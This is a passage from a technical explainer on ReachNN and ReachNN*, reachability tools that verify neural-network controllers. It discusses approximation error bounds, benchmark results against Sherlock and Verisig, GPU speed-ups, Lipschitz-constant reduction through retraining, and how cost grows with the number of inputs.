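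Splitting a box adds computation because Flow* has to integrate the plant separately for each piece that has a different polynomial. Cutting a box into four pieces means four integrations, and cutting each result again at the next step gives sixteen pieces. After 35 steps there are about 10^21. Merging the pieces back into a single box after each step stops this growth, but it discards the link between the state and the starting point, which was the reason for using polynomials. It is more practical to cut the initial set once and run the whole analysis separately for each part. The later boxes then tend to be smaller too, although the cut does not directly remove the part of their width that comes from accumulated error intervals.

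### How errors feed back through the loop

The next box has to cover the effect of ε, so a larger error produces a wider box, which in turn produces a larger error. Whether this growth levels off or continues depends on how strongly the controller pulls the states together.

The plant x' = u with a control step of half a second gives a simple model. Suppose the polynomial part of the control halves the width w of the set at each step. An error of ±ε in the control moves the state by up to ε/2 either way, so it adds ε to the width. Suppose also that the smooth law applies with M/(8d) = 1, so that ε = w² + δ. Then

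next width = w/2 + w² + δ.

With δ = 0, sets narrower than 0.5 shrink towards zero and wider sets keep growing. For example, a width of 0.4 shrinks to 0.36, 0.31 and 0.25, while a width of 0.6 grows to 0.66, 0.77, 0.97 and 1.42. With δ = 0.05, this threshold drops to 0.36, so a set that starts at 0.4 now grows, and one that starts at 0.3 shrinks only to about 0.14. If δ exceeds 0.0625, every starting width grows without limit.

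The model omits most of a real plant's behavior, but it shows why tightness matters much more than the size of a single error suggests. A modest change in δ can decide whether the proof succeeds. The model also shows why "unknown" results often come with flowpipes that suddenly blow up after several orderly steps. Huang and colleagues saw this with a pendulum on a cart. The controller's computed Lipschitz constant was 874.5, and the error bound grew rapidly until, at the tenth of 25 steps, it was too large for the analysis to continue.

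### Reading the published error bounds

Huang and colleagues list, for each of 24 controllers, the degree, the target for δ and the resulting error bound ε. The actual grid term is never more than its target. So whenever ε exceeds the target, the difference is a lower limit on the largest gap between the network and P, and therefore on the real error. When ε sits just below the target, the gap was probably negligible. Six of the rows illustrate the range:

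| Benchmark and controller | Widest side of the initial box | Degree | Target δ | Reported ε | Real error at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ReLU | 0.1 | (1, 1) | 0.001 | 0.0010 | – |
| 1, sigmoid | 0.1 | (3, 3) | 0.001 | 0.0077 | 0.0067 |
| 2, ReLU and tanh | 0.2 | (3, 3) | 0.001 | 0.0215 | 0.0205 |
| 3, ReLU | 0.1 | (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.0205 | 0.0105 |
| 4, tanh | 0.02 | (2, 2, 2) | 0.01 | 0.0096 | – |
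| 5, sigmoid | 0.02 | (2, 2, 2) | 0.004 | 0.0039 | – |

In 11 of the 24 rows, including all eight for benchmarks 4 and 5, ε is at or below the target. Both benchmarks have three inputs and start from boxes only 0.02 wide, where the smooth law predicts very small errors. A higher degree would not have reduced ε there; only a finer grid or a smaller L would have.

The second and third rows of the table show the opposite. For the mixed controller of benchmark 2, at least 95% of ε was real error, so no grid could have brought it below 0.0205. A target of 0.01 instead of 0.001 would have needed about a hundredth of the comparisons and raised ε only to about 0.03. The ReLU controller of benchmark 3 also has a substantial real error, so at least one kink must have crossed a box. At degree 1 in one input, a kink in the middle of an interval gives an error of a quarter of the width times the change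 in slope. On a box 0.1 wide, a change in slope of 0.42 would account for 0.0105.

Huang and colleagues measured errors of about 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks on benchmark 2's initial box, which is hard to reconcile with the table. The reported bounds for the same controllers imply real errors of at least 0.009, nearly a hundred times larger. The paper gives one ε per run without identifying its control step. The most likely explanation is that it comes from a later step, when the box was wider or lay where the network bends more sharply. If so, measurements on the initial box are of little use for predicting how tight the bound will be later in the run.

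Two of the targets look like misprints. In benchmark 5, the mixed controller has a target of 0.04 and an ε of 0.0039, while the other three controllers have a target of 0.004. Benchmark 6 has four inputs and boxes at most 0.03 wide. Its target is 0.001 in every row, but its bounds are between 0.008 and 0.016, which would mean surprisingly large real errors on such small boxes. Fan and colleagues list 0.01 in their table for the same controllers. If that was the target, three of the four bounds fit the usual pattern of nearly exact polynomials.

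A small ε also does not guarantee that the proof will succeed. In benchmark 2, the proof succeeded for the sigmoid controller with ε = 0.0200 but failed for the tanh controller with ε = 0.0194. The two networks steer the plant along different paths, and the same error can shrink along one path and grow along the other.

### Choosing δ, the degree and the splits

Neither ReachNN paper gives a method for choosing these settings, but the scaling laws suggest one.

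1. Find out how much error the proof can tolerate. Run the loop with P and a guessed ε, skipping the error calculation, and raise ε until the final set no longer fits inside the goal. These runs prove nothing, but they need almost no network evaluations.

2. Measure the gap cheaply. Build P at degree 1 or 2 and compare it with the network at a few hundred cell centres. For the one-neuron controller, 100 comparisons came within 1% of the real error. Do this on boxes from several control steps of the trial run, since the first box can be misleading.

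3. If the gap is well below the tolerance, keep the degree and give the rest of the tolerance to δ. The number of cells grows like 1/δ^m for m inputs, so the largest δ that still works is the cheapest.

4. If the gap is too large, double the degree and measure again. A gap that halves indicates smooth bending, and raising the degree further is worthwhile. A gap that falls by only about 30% indicates a kink, and a smaller box will usually be the better remedy.

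5. Raise the degree where it counts. In the smooth law each input contributes M_j·w_j²/(8d_j). If a box is 0.2 by 0.02 and the controller bends equally in both directions, degree (4, 1) gives half the error bound of degree (2, 2), with 10 grid points instead of 9.

6. If Flow* becomes too slow before the gap is small enough, cut the initial set in two along the input that contributes most, and analyse the halves separately. Higher degrees slow Flow* down because they bring more terms and, in the published runs, Taylor models of higher order.

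7. Avoid making δ much smaller than the gap. With δ equal to the gap, ε is twice the gap. Reducing δ to a tenth of the gap brings ε down to 1.1 times the gap, a saving of 45%, but takes 100 times as many comparisons with two inputs and 10,000 times as many with four.

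## What could ReachNN and ReachNN* verify, and how fast?

In 2019, Huang and colleagues ran ReachNN on 24 controllers for six small systems and proved that 16 of them reach their goal. The runs took between two minutes and nine hours. ReachNN* moved the sampling to a graphics processor and ran the same benchmarks at least seven times faster.

### The 2019 experiment

Systems 1 to 3 have two state variables, systems 4 and 5 have three, and system 6 has four. System 6 is the cart with a rotating weight on which Dutta and colleagues had tested Sherlock. Each system can start anywhere in a box whose sides are 0.02 to 0.2 long. The proof has to show that, for every starting state, x1 and x2 lie inside a goal box after a fixed number of control steps. The number of steps ranges from 5 to 60, or from half a second to seven seconds of motion.

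Every system has four controllers: one each with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, and one that mixes ReLU with tanh or sigmoid. Each network takes all the state variables as input and outputs a single control value. Counting the output layer, the networks have three layers in systems 1 to 4 and four layers in systems 5 and 6. Their hidden layers have 20 neurons each, except in system 5, where they have 100. ReachNN used Bernstein polynomials of degree 1 in each input for all the ReLU controllers and all the system 6 controllers, and of degree 2 or 3 for the rest. It ran on a desktop computer with 12 processor cores.

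Huang and colleagues also ran Sherlock on the ReLU controllers and Verisig on the sigmoid and tanh controllers. The table shows 11 of the 24 cases. A dash means the tool cannot handle that kind of network.

| System | Inputs | Controller | ReachNN | Sherlock | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ReLU | Yes, 3,184 s | Yes, 41 s | – |
| 1 | 2 | sigmoid | Yes, 779 s | – | Unknown |
| 1 | 2 | tanh | Unknown | – | Unknown |
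| 2 | 2 | ReLU and tanh | Yes, 543 s | – | – |
| 3 | 2 | tanh | Yes, 1,481 s | – | Yes, 26 s |
| 5 | 3 | ReLU | Yes, 5,487 s | Yes, 12 s | – |
| 5 | 3 | sigmoid | No, 8,842 s | – | Unknown |
| 6 | 4 | ReLU | Yes, 7,842 s | Yes, 33 s | – |
| 6 | 4 | sigmoid | No, 32,499 s | – | Yes, 34 s |
| 6 | 4 | tanh | No, 3,683 s | – | Yes, 35 s |
| 6 | 4 | ReLU and tanh | Yes, 10,032 s | – | – |

On the 24 cases, ReachNN returned 16 Yes, 5 Unknown and 3 No. It proved all six ReLU cases, four of the six cases each for sigmoid and mixed networks, and two of the six tanh cases.

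Huang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to relatively large approximation errors, but the published error bounds don't fully support this. In system 5, the error bound ε was 0.0040 for the ReLU controller, which ReachNN verified, and 0.0039 for the other three, which it didn't. If the controller did not react to the change, a control error of 0.004 lasting the full two seconds would move each state variable by less than 0.01, while the goal box is 0.12 by 0.17. Either ε was larger at a control step other than the one reported, or the feedback loop amplified the error.

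### Comparison with Sherlock and Verisig

ReachNN (2019) offered no advantage over Sherlock for pure ReLU controllers. Both tools proved all six ReLU cases, but Sherlock took 3 to 139 seconds and ReachNN took 128 to 7,842 seconds, making it 7 to about 460 times slower, depending on the case.

Huang and colleagues attribute the slowness to the number of samples that the error bound needs. The amount of computation per sample also matters. Evaluating a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons takes 2·20 + 20·20 + 20 = 460 multiplications. The network for system 5, which has three inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, takes 20,400. This is probably why system 5 was so slow even though its initial box is only 0.02 wide.

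ReachNN and Verisig each verified six of the 12 sigmoid and tanh cases. Both verified the sigmoid and tanh controllers of systems 3 and 4, where Verisig took 7 to 27 seconds and ReachNN took 244 to 1,481 seconds. Only ReachNN verified the sigmoid controllers of systems 1 and 2, and only Verisig verified the sigmoid and tanh controllers of system 6. Neither tool verified the remaining four cases.

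Verisig and ReachNN also differ in which step takes the most time. *Case Study* (2019) tested Verisig on an autonomous racing car and found that the network took only about 10% of the verification time, while the plant and its sensors took the rest. In ReachNN, checking the polynomial against the network took most of the time.

ReachNN was the only one of the three tools that could analyse the mixed networks. It verified four of the six, in 108 to 10,032 seconds, which is the strongest result of the experiment. It also verified the sigmoid controllers of systems 1 and 2, for a total of six proofs that neither of the other tools could produce.

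### What Yes, No and Unknown mean

A Yes means that the overapproximation at some step lies entirely inside the goal, which proves the claim.

An overapproximation can also refute a claim, but only when it lies entirely outside the goal. Suppose the goal is that x1 lies between 0 and 0.2 at step 10. If the overapproximation puts x1 between 0.3 and 0.5, no trajectory is in the goal at that step, and the claim is false. If it puts x1 between 0.1 and 0.3, the result is inconclusive, because the true range might be 0.15 to 0.18. Similarly, an overapproximation that lies entirely inside a region the system must avoid proves a violation.

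Refuting a claim is usually easier without overapproximation. The claim covers every starting state, so one accurately simulated trajectory that misses the goal disproves it.

The published answers include a step number. Huang and colleagues define "Unknown(n)" to mean that the enclosure did not fit inside the goal at any step up to n, and that the flowpipes began to blow up after step n. They define "No(n)" to mean that the system has not reached the goal at step n. This definition covers only step n and does not specify whether the enclosure missed the goal completely or merely failed to fit inside it.

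### The disagreement over system 6

For system 6, ReachNN returned No(7) for the sigmoid and tanh controllers, while Verisig proved that both reach the goal at step 10. These results are compatible because they refer to different times. Each control step lasts half a second, so step 7 ends after 3.5 seconds and step 10 after 5 seconds.

The equations show that step 7 is simply too early:

x1' = x2, x2' = −x1 + 0.1·sin(x3), x3' = x4, x4' = u.

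The cart swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. The controller can influence it only through the term 0.1·sin(x3), which never exceeds 0.1 in size. Without that term, a cart starting in the middle of the initial box, at x1 = −0.76 and x2 = −0.44, would be at x1 = 0.87 after 3.5 seconds and at 0.21 after 5 seconds. The term can shift x1 by at most 0.21 in the first 3.5 seconds. So at 3.5 seconds (step 7), x1 is at least 0.64 whatever the controller does, but the goal requires it to be at most 0.2.

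No(7) is thus true of every possible controller, including the ReLU and mixed controllers that ReachNN proved reach the goal at step 10. It isn't evidence against Verisig's result or those two controllers.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a newer tool from the same group, reports a rerun of ReachNN* on all six systems that supports this reading. ReachNN* verified all three controllers that had received a No in 2019, taking 13,350 seconds for the sigmoid controller of system 6, 2,416 for the tanh controller of system 6 and 41 for the sigmoid controller of system 5. The No for system 5 is harder to explain because it referred to step 10, when the ReLU controller of that system reached the goal. The enclosure may have overlapped the goal without fitting inside it. If the networks were the same in both experiments, none of the three No answers was a refutation.

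*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) compares the areas of the reachable sets that ReachNN* and Verisig computed at a fixed time. Verisig's sets were far tighter on system 6, with an area of 18 against 142 for the sigmoid controller and 20 against 185 for the tanh controller. On the sigmoid controller of system 2, which ReachNN had proved and Verisig had not, ReachNN* was slightly tighter, with 114 against 125.

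### How ReachNN* works

ReachNN* needs two input files. One is a C++ file with the plant's equations, the initial set, the target, any unsafe region and the time limit. The other describes the network. Users can also give a target Lipschitz constant if they want the tool to retrain the controller.

The program has four main modules:

- The polynomial approximation generator, written in Python, builds the Bernstein polynomial on the current box.
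- The approximation error analyser, also in Python, computes L layer by layer and then the sampled bound.
- Flow* integrates the plant over the control step and checks each flowpipe against the target and the unsafe region.
- The knowledge distillator, which is optional, trains a replacement network with a smaller Lipschitz constant.

The first three modules run in turn at every control step. The tool stops and returns Yes as soon as the reachable set at some time lies inside the target and no flowpipe so far has touched the unsafe region. It also stops if a flowpipe enters the unsafe region, if the reachable set overlaps the target without fitting inside it, or if the flowpipes blow up. The tool also produces a script that plots the flowpipes.

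Stopping at the first partial overlap can miss a proof. A set that gradually moves into the target overlaps it before fitting inside, so a later step might have given a Yes. Fan and colleagues describe the rule but don't discuss this case.

### Why the sampling step suits a GPU

A graphics processor (GPU) has many small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data at once. This suits the sampled bound, whose cells can be processed independently until the last step, which takes the largest gap. A program can stack thousands of cell centres as the rows of one matrix and pass them through a network layer with a single matrix multiplication, the operation that machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow are built for.

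The grid requires a lot of computation even for two inputs. Suppose the ReLU controller of system 1 had L = 10. With a box 0.1 wide and a target grid term of 0.001, the grid rule would give 1,415 cells along each side, or about two million comparisons per control step. Each network evaluation takes 460 multiplications, so the evaluations alone would take almost a billion multiplications per step, and the analysis has 35 control steps.

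The rest of the method gains little from a GPU. Each control step depends on the reachable set from the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel, and Flow* still runs on the CPU.

### Speed-ups from 7 to 422

Fan and colleagues ran both tools on the same model of 12-core processor and gave ReachNN* an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 2060, a consumer graphics card. These are 8 of the 12 cases they list:

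| System | Controller | ReachNN | ReachNN* | Speed-up | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU | 3,184 s | 26 s | 122 | Yes |
| 1 | sigmoid | 779 s | 76 s | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | ReLU and tanh | 589 s | 76 s | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | ReLU | 128 s | 5 s | 26 | Yes |
| 6 | ReLU | 7,842 s | 1,126 s | 7 | Yes |
| 6 | sigmoid | 32,499 s | 77 s | 422 | No, step 7 |
| 6 | tanh | 3,683 s | 11 s | 335 | No, step 7 |
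| 6 | ReLU and tanh | 10,032 s | 1,410 s | 7 | Yes |

The speed-ups here are the ratios of the two times. For the first row, the paper prints 112, which doesn't match its own times.

The two largest speed-ups come from runs that ended with No at step 7. They are a poor guide to how long a finished proof takes, since ReachNN* needed 13,350 seconds when it later completed the sigmoid case. The speed-ups in the other ten cases range from 7 to 122, and six are about 10 or less.

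On system 1, the sigmoid, tanh and mixed controllers took 779, 543 and 589 seconds with ReachNN, but each took 76 seconds with ReachNN*. All three use degree (3, 3) and 35 control steps, so the Flow* computation is about the same for each. Most likely, the GPU made the sampling take almost no time and the remaining 76 seconds are mostly Flow*, which may explain why the speedup is often modest. The ReLU controller, with only degree (1, 1), took 26 seconds. On system 6, by contrast, sampling probably remained the bottleneck, because the ReLU case fell from 1,126 seconds to 12 after retraining reduced the controller's Lipschitz constant.

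The GPU also made ReachNN* competitive with Sherlock on some ReLU controllers. In the *POLAR* rerun, ReachNN* was faster on systems 1, 3 and 4, taking 89 seconds against Sherlock's 143 on system 3, for example. Sherlock remained faster by two seconds on system 2 and by much more on the larger problems, taking 15 seconds against 117 on system 5 and 35 against 1,130 on system 6. Sherlock used a single processor core in this comparison.

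A run can take hours even on a GPU. Fan and colleagues' run on system 1 with an added region to avoid took 12,718 seconds, about three and a half hours, and ended in Unknown.

### Results on other tests

In the *POLAR* rerun, ReachNN* proved 20 of the 24 cases, four more than in 2019. It proved five cases that had been Unknown or No, but returned Unknown for the mixed controller of system 2, which both earlier papers list as proved. This difference probably comes from the chosen settings, although one of the tables could contain an error. On system 6, ReachNN* ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes, so the researchers had to use one with 128.

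*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), a paper by another group, reports that ReachNN* failed to verify 15 of 28 cases.

*ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) covers the 2020 round of the annual competition, in which ReachNN* also took part. ReachNN* verified one problem with the original controller, a cart with a rotating weight controlled by a network mixing ReLU and tanh, in 1,583 seconds. NNV, another tool in the competition, returned "unknown" on the same problem. ReachNN* verified the cruise control problem and a second cart with a 300-neuron controller only after retraining the networks.

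It had no result on the other five problems:

- The airplane model has 12 inputs, and the resulting polynomials made Flow* run out of memory.
- The unicycle model of a car needs two control inputs, and ReachNN* accepts only networks with one output, a limit of the program rather than of the method.
- The aircraft collision avoidance system evolves in discrete time steps, and the tool supports only differential equations.
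- For the single and double pendulums, Johnson and colleagues give no reason. The double pendulum has two motors, so the limit of one output probably ruled it out. For the single pendulum, two other tools found that the controller violates its specification, which left nothing to prove.

### Using the code

The ReachNN* code is public. To analyse a new system, a user adapts one of the example C++ files to describe the plant, adds the network file, and runs a script with the system's name and a target error bound. The user has to choose that target by judging how sensitive the system is to control errors. The result appears in a text file, and the plotting program Gnuplot draws the flowpipes.

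According to the instructions, systems 1 to 5 need at least 3 gigabytes of memory and system 6 needs at least 8, far less than the *POLAR* researchers needed. The developers provide a ready-made virtual machine, but it can't use a GPU, so its running times differ from the published ones.

The software's installation instructions are for Ubuntu 18.04, whose standard support ended in 2023, and Python 3.6, whose support ended in 2021. They still list the October 2020 paper on ReachNN* as forthcoming. Anyone running the tool today will probably have to recreate an old software environment or start from the virtual machine.

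## Does a smaller Lipschitz constant make the controller easier to verify?

A smaller Lipschitz constant makes a controller easier to verify with ReachNN, and can make the difference between a proof and a result of "unknown". But the usual way to get a smaller constant is to retrain the network, and the proof then applies to the retrained controller, not the original.

### How L affects cost and success

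The grid rule puts L·w_j·√m/δ cells along input j, so the total number of comparisons grows like L^m. A controller with ten times the L needs 100 times as many comparisons if it has two inputs, and 10,000 times as many if it has four.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, measured the effect on system 1 of the ReachNN benchmarks. They trained three networks with ReLU and tanh units to imitate the same optimal controller, each with a different L. The table lists their runs with the number of comparisons the grid rule gives for a box 0.1 wide and δ = 0.005. They don't state the δ they used, so the counts only illustrate the rule.

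| L | Cells per side | Comparisons per control step | Measured time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.34 | 265 | about 70,000 | 1,063 s | Proved, 30 steps |
| 100 | 2,829 | 8 million | 6,668 s | Unknown, 30 steps |
| 390 | 11,031 | 122 million | 13 hours | Unknown, 5 steps |

The count rises 114-fold from the first row to the second, but the time rises only sixfold. Flow* takes up part of each run's time, and the L that ReachNN computes on a small box can be well below the network's global value. The third run took more than two and a half hours per control step, compared with 35 seconds for the first.

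The run with L = 100 completed all 30 steps but still failed. A finer grid can't always fix this, because a steeper controller often also curves more sharply, which increases the polynomial's actual approximation error.

Fan and colleagues ran similar tests with the other two tools, Sherlock and Verisig. Sherlock proved the goal in 6 seconds for ReLU networks with L = 8.3, 50 and 93.6. Verisig failed on three tanh networks with L = 11.3, 100 and 400, after 22, 14 and 5 steps. They conclude that the blow-up comes mainly from how the tools build their enclosures, since Sherlock's enclosures stayed tight as L grew. But the tools were tested on different networks, and Sherlock was not tested above L = 93.6, so the comparison does not show whether this conclusion holds for the steepest controllers.

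### Copying a controller while lowering L

Knowledge distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Fan and colleagues adapted it to also give the student a smaller Lipschitz constant. Their method doesn't need the teacher's training data, because it samples states at random and uses the teacher's outputs on them as training targets. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it can in principle copy the teacher exactly.

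Training works on two losses:

J_loss = average of (κ_student(x) − κ_teacher(x))² over the sampled states,

J_lip = (L − L_target)².

Here L is the product of the layer norms, which depends only on the student's weights. With a target of 0, training reduces L as far as it can.

The obvious approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the two. Fan and colleagues object that the weight is hard to tune, and that a weighted sum makes it difficult to tell when L could still fall at no cost in accuracy. They compute the two gradients g_loss and g_lip separately and combine them by a rule that depends on the sign of their dot product:

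- If the dot product is positive, one step can reduce both losses. The update follows the bisector of the angle between the gradients, and its length is that of their average projected onto the bisector.
- If the dot product is negative and the copying error is above a set tolerance, accuracy has priority. The update is g_loss with its component along g_lip removed, so to first order it improves the copy and leaves L alone.
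- If the dot product is negative and the copying error is within the tolerance, L has priority. The update is g_lip with its component along g_loss removed.

For example, with two weights, let g_loss = (4, 0) and g_lip = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 2.4, and the update is (2, 1), which lies along their bisector. A plain average would be (2.3, 0.4), which is much closer in direction to g_loss, the longer gradient. If instead g_lip = (−0.6, 0.8), the dot product is −2.4, and removing the conflicting component from g_loss leaves (2.56, 1.92), which is perpendicular to g_lip.

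The projection formula in the paper divides by the length of g_lip instead of the squared length, so it is correct only when g_lip has length 1. With g_lip = (−6, 8), it gives (−10.4, 19.2), and a descent step along that vector would make the copy worse.

The method also randomly varies the tolerance between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value to avoid getting stuck. In the run that Fan and colleagues plot, L and the copying error alternately rise and fall, but L drifts downwards overall.

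### Results of retraining

Their main test is a car that moves at constant speed through a corridor with a square obstacle, while a network with three inputs and 40 hidden neurons steers. The car has to reach a target region at the 40th control step without touching anything. Simulated trajectories of the original controller all succeeded, but ReachNN couldn't prove it:

| Controller | L | Result | Time |
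|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244.3 | Unknown, step 15 | 13 hours |
| Retrained, target 100 | 100.0 | Unknown, step 34 | 13,765 s |
| Retrained, target 0 | 13.1 | Proved, all 40 steps | 4,657 s |

With three inputs, reducing L from 244.3 to 13.1 would cut the number of comparisons about 6,500-fold at equal δ and box size. The time per control step fell only 27-fold, which also suggests that the sample count alone doesn't determine the running time. The same treatment helped Verisig less. On a separate tanh controller for the car, reducing L from 348.6 to 17.1 delayed Verisig's failure from step 6 to step 18, but it still produced no proof.

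Huang and colleagues had already tried a simpler version on the pendulum on a cart, where the analysis had broken down at step 10 of 25. They trained a new network to minimize the copying error plus a multiple of L. L fell from 874.5 to 14.7, the flowpipes became much tighter, and the simulated behaviour stayed comparable. But the new network also had three layers of 50 neurons, while the original had five layers, some only one or two neurons wide, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the smaller L.

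The largest gain comes from ReachNN*, which includes the two-gradient method as an option. Fan and colleagues (2020) returned to the run on system 1 with an added region to avoid, which had ended in "unknown" after 12,718 seconds. After they retrained the controller with a target L of 0 and a copying tolerance of 0.4, the proof took 103 seconds, about 123 times faster. Including retraining, which took 245 seconds on average, the whole procedure was about 37 times faster.

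Retraining also changed the result from "unknown" to a proof for the tanh controllers of systems 1 and 2, although the running times barely changed (76 to 70 seconds and 71 to 69 seconds). Sampling on the graphics processor probably already took up little of that time, so the benefit was a tighter enclosure. On system 6, which has four inputs, retraining cut the time to complete the mixed controller's proof from 1,410 to 674 seconds.

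### The proof covers the student

A proof about the student is useful only if the student is the network deployed, because the proof doesn't carry over to the original network. The copying error is an average over sampled states, so it doesn't bound the largest difference between the two networks.

The permitted difference between the student's and teacher's outputs isn't small either. If the tolerance of 0.4 is a mean squared error, as in the 2019 method, the outputs may typically differ by 0.63. By comparison, the error bounds ε in the original ReachNN runs on system 1 were between 0.001 and 0.015. Under the same assumption, the car's tolerance of 0.05 permits a typical difference of 0.22 in a steering signal that runs from −1 to 1.

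Transferring the proof from the network with the smaller Lipschitz constant to the original requires a number ρ that bounds the difference between the two networks everywhere on the box. The error bound ε + ρ then covers the original. A sampling grid is a poor way to find ρ, because the Lipschitz constant of the difference can be as large as the sum of the two networks' constants, so the number of grid points needed still depends on the original's large L.

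Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, bound the difference between the large and the reduced network without a grid. They join the two into one network that runs both on the same input and subtracts the outputs, then use an existing tool for output ranges to compute a bound ρ on the result. They report a significant reduction in verification time on a cruise control system. Their proposition widens the reduced network's output set by ρ/2, but the margin has to be ρ. If the original always outputs 1 and the reduced network always outputs 0, then ρ = 1, and a margin of 1/2 around 0 misses 1.

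Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, link the teacher and student controllers statistically instead. Their teacher takes camera images as input, which no closed-loop verifier can handle, while their students take only the physical state. They train the students with the two-gradient method, compute reachable sets for them, and widen the sets by a difference estimated from sampled trajectories. The guarantee holds with at least 95% probability for random starting states. They found that a lower limit on L almost always tightened the student's reachable sets but could increase the difference between student and teacher. To address this, they divided the initial set and trained a separate student for each part. On the pendulum, going from one student to four raised the share of truly safe starting regions that they could verify from 47% to 79%.

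### What a small L can cost in control

L limits how strongly a controller can react. For example, if a controller for the unstable plant x' = x + u outputs 0 at x = 0 and has L at most 1, the control can never exceed x in magnitude, so no state moves back towards zero. A verifier could easily analyse such a controller but could never prove that it stabilises the plant.

Real tasks can require large gains. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) trains controllers under a fixed limit on L, set at or slightly above the gain of a standard linear controller for the same plant. The limits are 3 for a unicycle model, 38 for an inverted pendulum and 84 for a pole on a cart. The gain of such a linear controller would be a sensible guide for choosing L_target, since with a target of 0 only the copying error stops L from falling too far.

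Some tasks seem to need a steep controller. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe a car that has to brake to avoid the vehicle ahead and then speed up to reach its goal. A network that does both needs a large L, and their attempt to train one with ReachNN's analysis over 75 control steps failed. They instead used a network for the first 6 steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

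The drawback was milder for the car in the corridor. The student with L = 13.1 turned more slowly than the others and passed closer to the obstacle, which reduced its safety margin. It still met the specification in simulation, and the proof confirms this.

A smaller L can also improve control, because a less steep controller reacts less to measurement errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Cocktail*, compared plain copies of a controller with copies that they trained to give similar outputs for slightly disturbed inputs, while penalising large weights:

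| System | L, plain copy | L, robust copy | Safe runs, plain | Safe runs, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 20.5 | 7.6 | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Three-variable system | 12.1 | 7.1 | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| Pole on a cart | 126.1 | 72.5 | 99.0% | 98.6% |

Each percentage comes from 500 random starting states, so a difference of 0.4 points amounts to two runs and means little. The robust copies also used 4% to 9% less control energy. When an adversary disturbed the measurements, the oscillator's plain copy used six times as much energy as the robust one.

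The gain in verification was much clearer. An invariant set is a region that the state never leaves once it is inside. Computing one for the oscillator with Bernstein polynomials took 32 minutes for the robust copy and about 11 hours for the plain one. On the three-variable system, the analysis finished within minutes for the robust copy but crashed after 12 steps for the plain one.

### Does the true constant fall as well?

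Retraining lowers the product of norms, but not necessarily the true Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the product as a proxy for comparing networks. In principle, the product could fall while the function stays the same. For example, setting all the weights of max(0, x) − max(0, x) to zero lowers the product from 2 to 0 without changing the output.

The car controller's true Lipschitz constant almost certainly fell. If the product is about as loose here as in Splittgerber's small trained networks, the original's true constant was between 70 and 190, while the student's is at most 13.1.

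A failed run therefore doesn't always require retraining. If the grid term dominates ε, computing a tighter L for the original network may be enough, though on networks this small that would probably reduce L by a factor of about three at best. If the real approximation error dominates, a controller that bends less helps, but a tighter L doesn't.

### Training against the verifier itself

L is an indirect target, and later methods train directly on the reachable sets. *Verification in the Loop* does this with ReachNN. It shifts the controller's parameters slightly in both directions, computes the reachable set for each shift, and measures how far the sets are from the unsafe region and the goal. The difference between the two measurements gives an approximate gradient for the next update. After about 55 updates of 86 seconds each, this produced a controller for the Van der Pol oscillator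 that provably reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe region. Tighter, slower analysis settings took about 40 updates of 115 seconds, so the total time was nearly the same. The network had only two hidden neurons, and the approach is hard to scale because every update needs several full reachability runs.

Differentiable bounds remove the need for trial shifts. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) use CROWN, a fast method that bounds a network between linear functions of its input, and add the volume of the computed reachable sets to the training loss. They trained two controllers for a unicycle model, one with a high weight on this volume and one with a low weight. The two behaved almost identically in simulation, but the first had much tighter computed sets, which makes it easier to verify. The volume penalty guarantees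 nothing by itself, so a final verification run is still necessary.

Shen and Chou (2026) combine CROWN with Taylor model flowpipes in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, so that the loss also covers plants described by differential equations. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) verifies during training over a gradually longer time horizon and trains further on the regions that fail verification. Like Geng and colleagues, it uses different controllers for different parts of the initial set.

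## What happens as the number of inputs grows?

Each input adds a dimension to both of ReachNN's grids, the coarse one that builds the polynomial and the fine one that bounds its error, so the computation for each grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In practice, this has limited the method to controllers with about four inputs. Newer tools verify controllers with six or twelve inputs, mostly because they use the network's weights instead of only sampling its output.

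### How the two counts grow

A polynomial of degree d in each of m inputs takes (d + 1)^m network evaluations and has up to (d + 1)^m coefficients. On a box with equal sides w, the grid rule gives (L·w·√m/δ)^m comparisons for the sampled bound. The table shows both counts for degree 3, L = 10, w = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The last column assumes a billion comparisons per second, which a graphics processor (GPU) could plausibly reach with a small network.

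| Inputs | Coefficients | Cells per side | Comparisons per control step | Time per control step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 142 | 20,164 | 0.00002 s |
| 3 | 64 | 174 | 5.3 million | 0.005 s |
| 4 | 256 | 200 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 s |
| 6 | 4,096 | 245 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 days |
| 12 | 16.8 million | 347 | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ years |

Narrower boxes reduce the number of comparisons, but it still grows rapidly with the number of inputs. With w = 0.02, three inputs need about 43,000 comparisons, six need 1.4 × 10¹⁰, and twelve need 1.4 × 10²². The correction that makes the grid term sound also grows, multiplying the count by 26 for six inputs and by about 15,000 for twelve.

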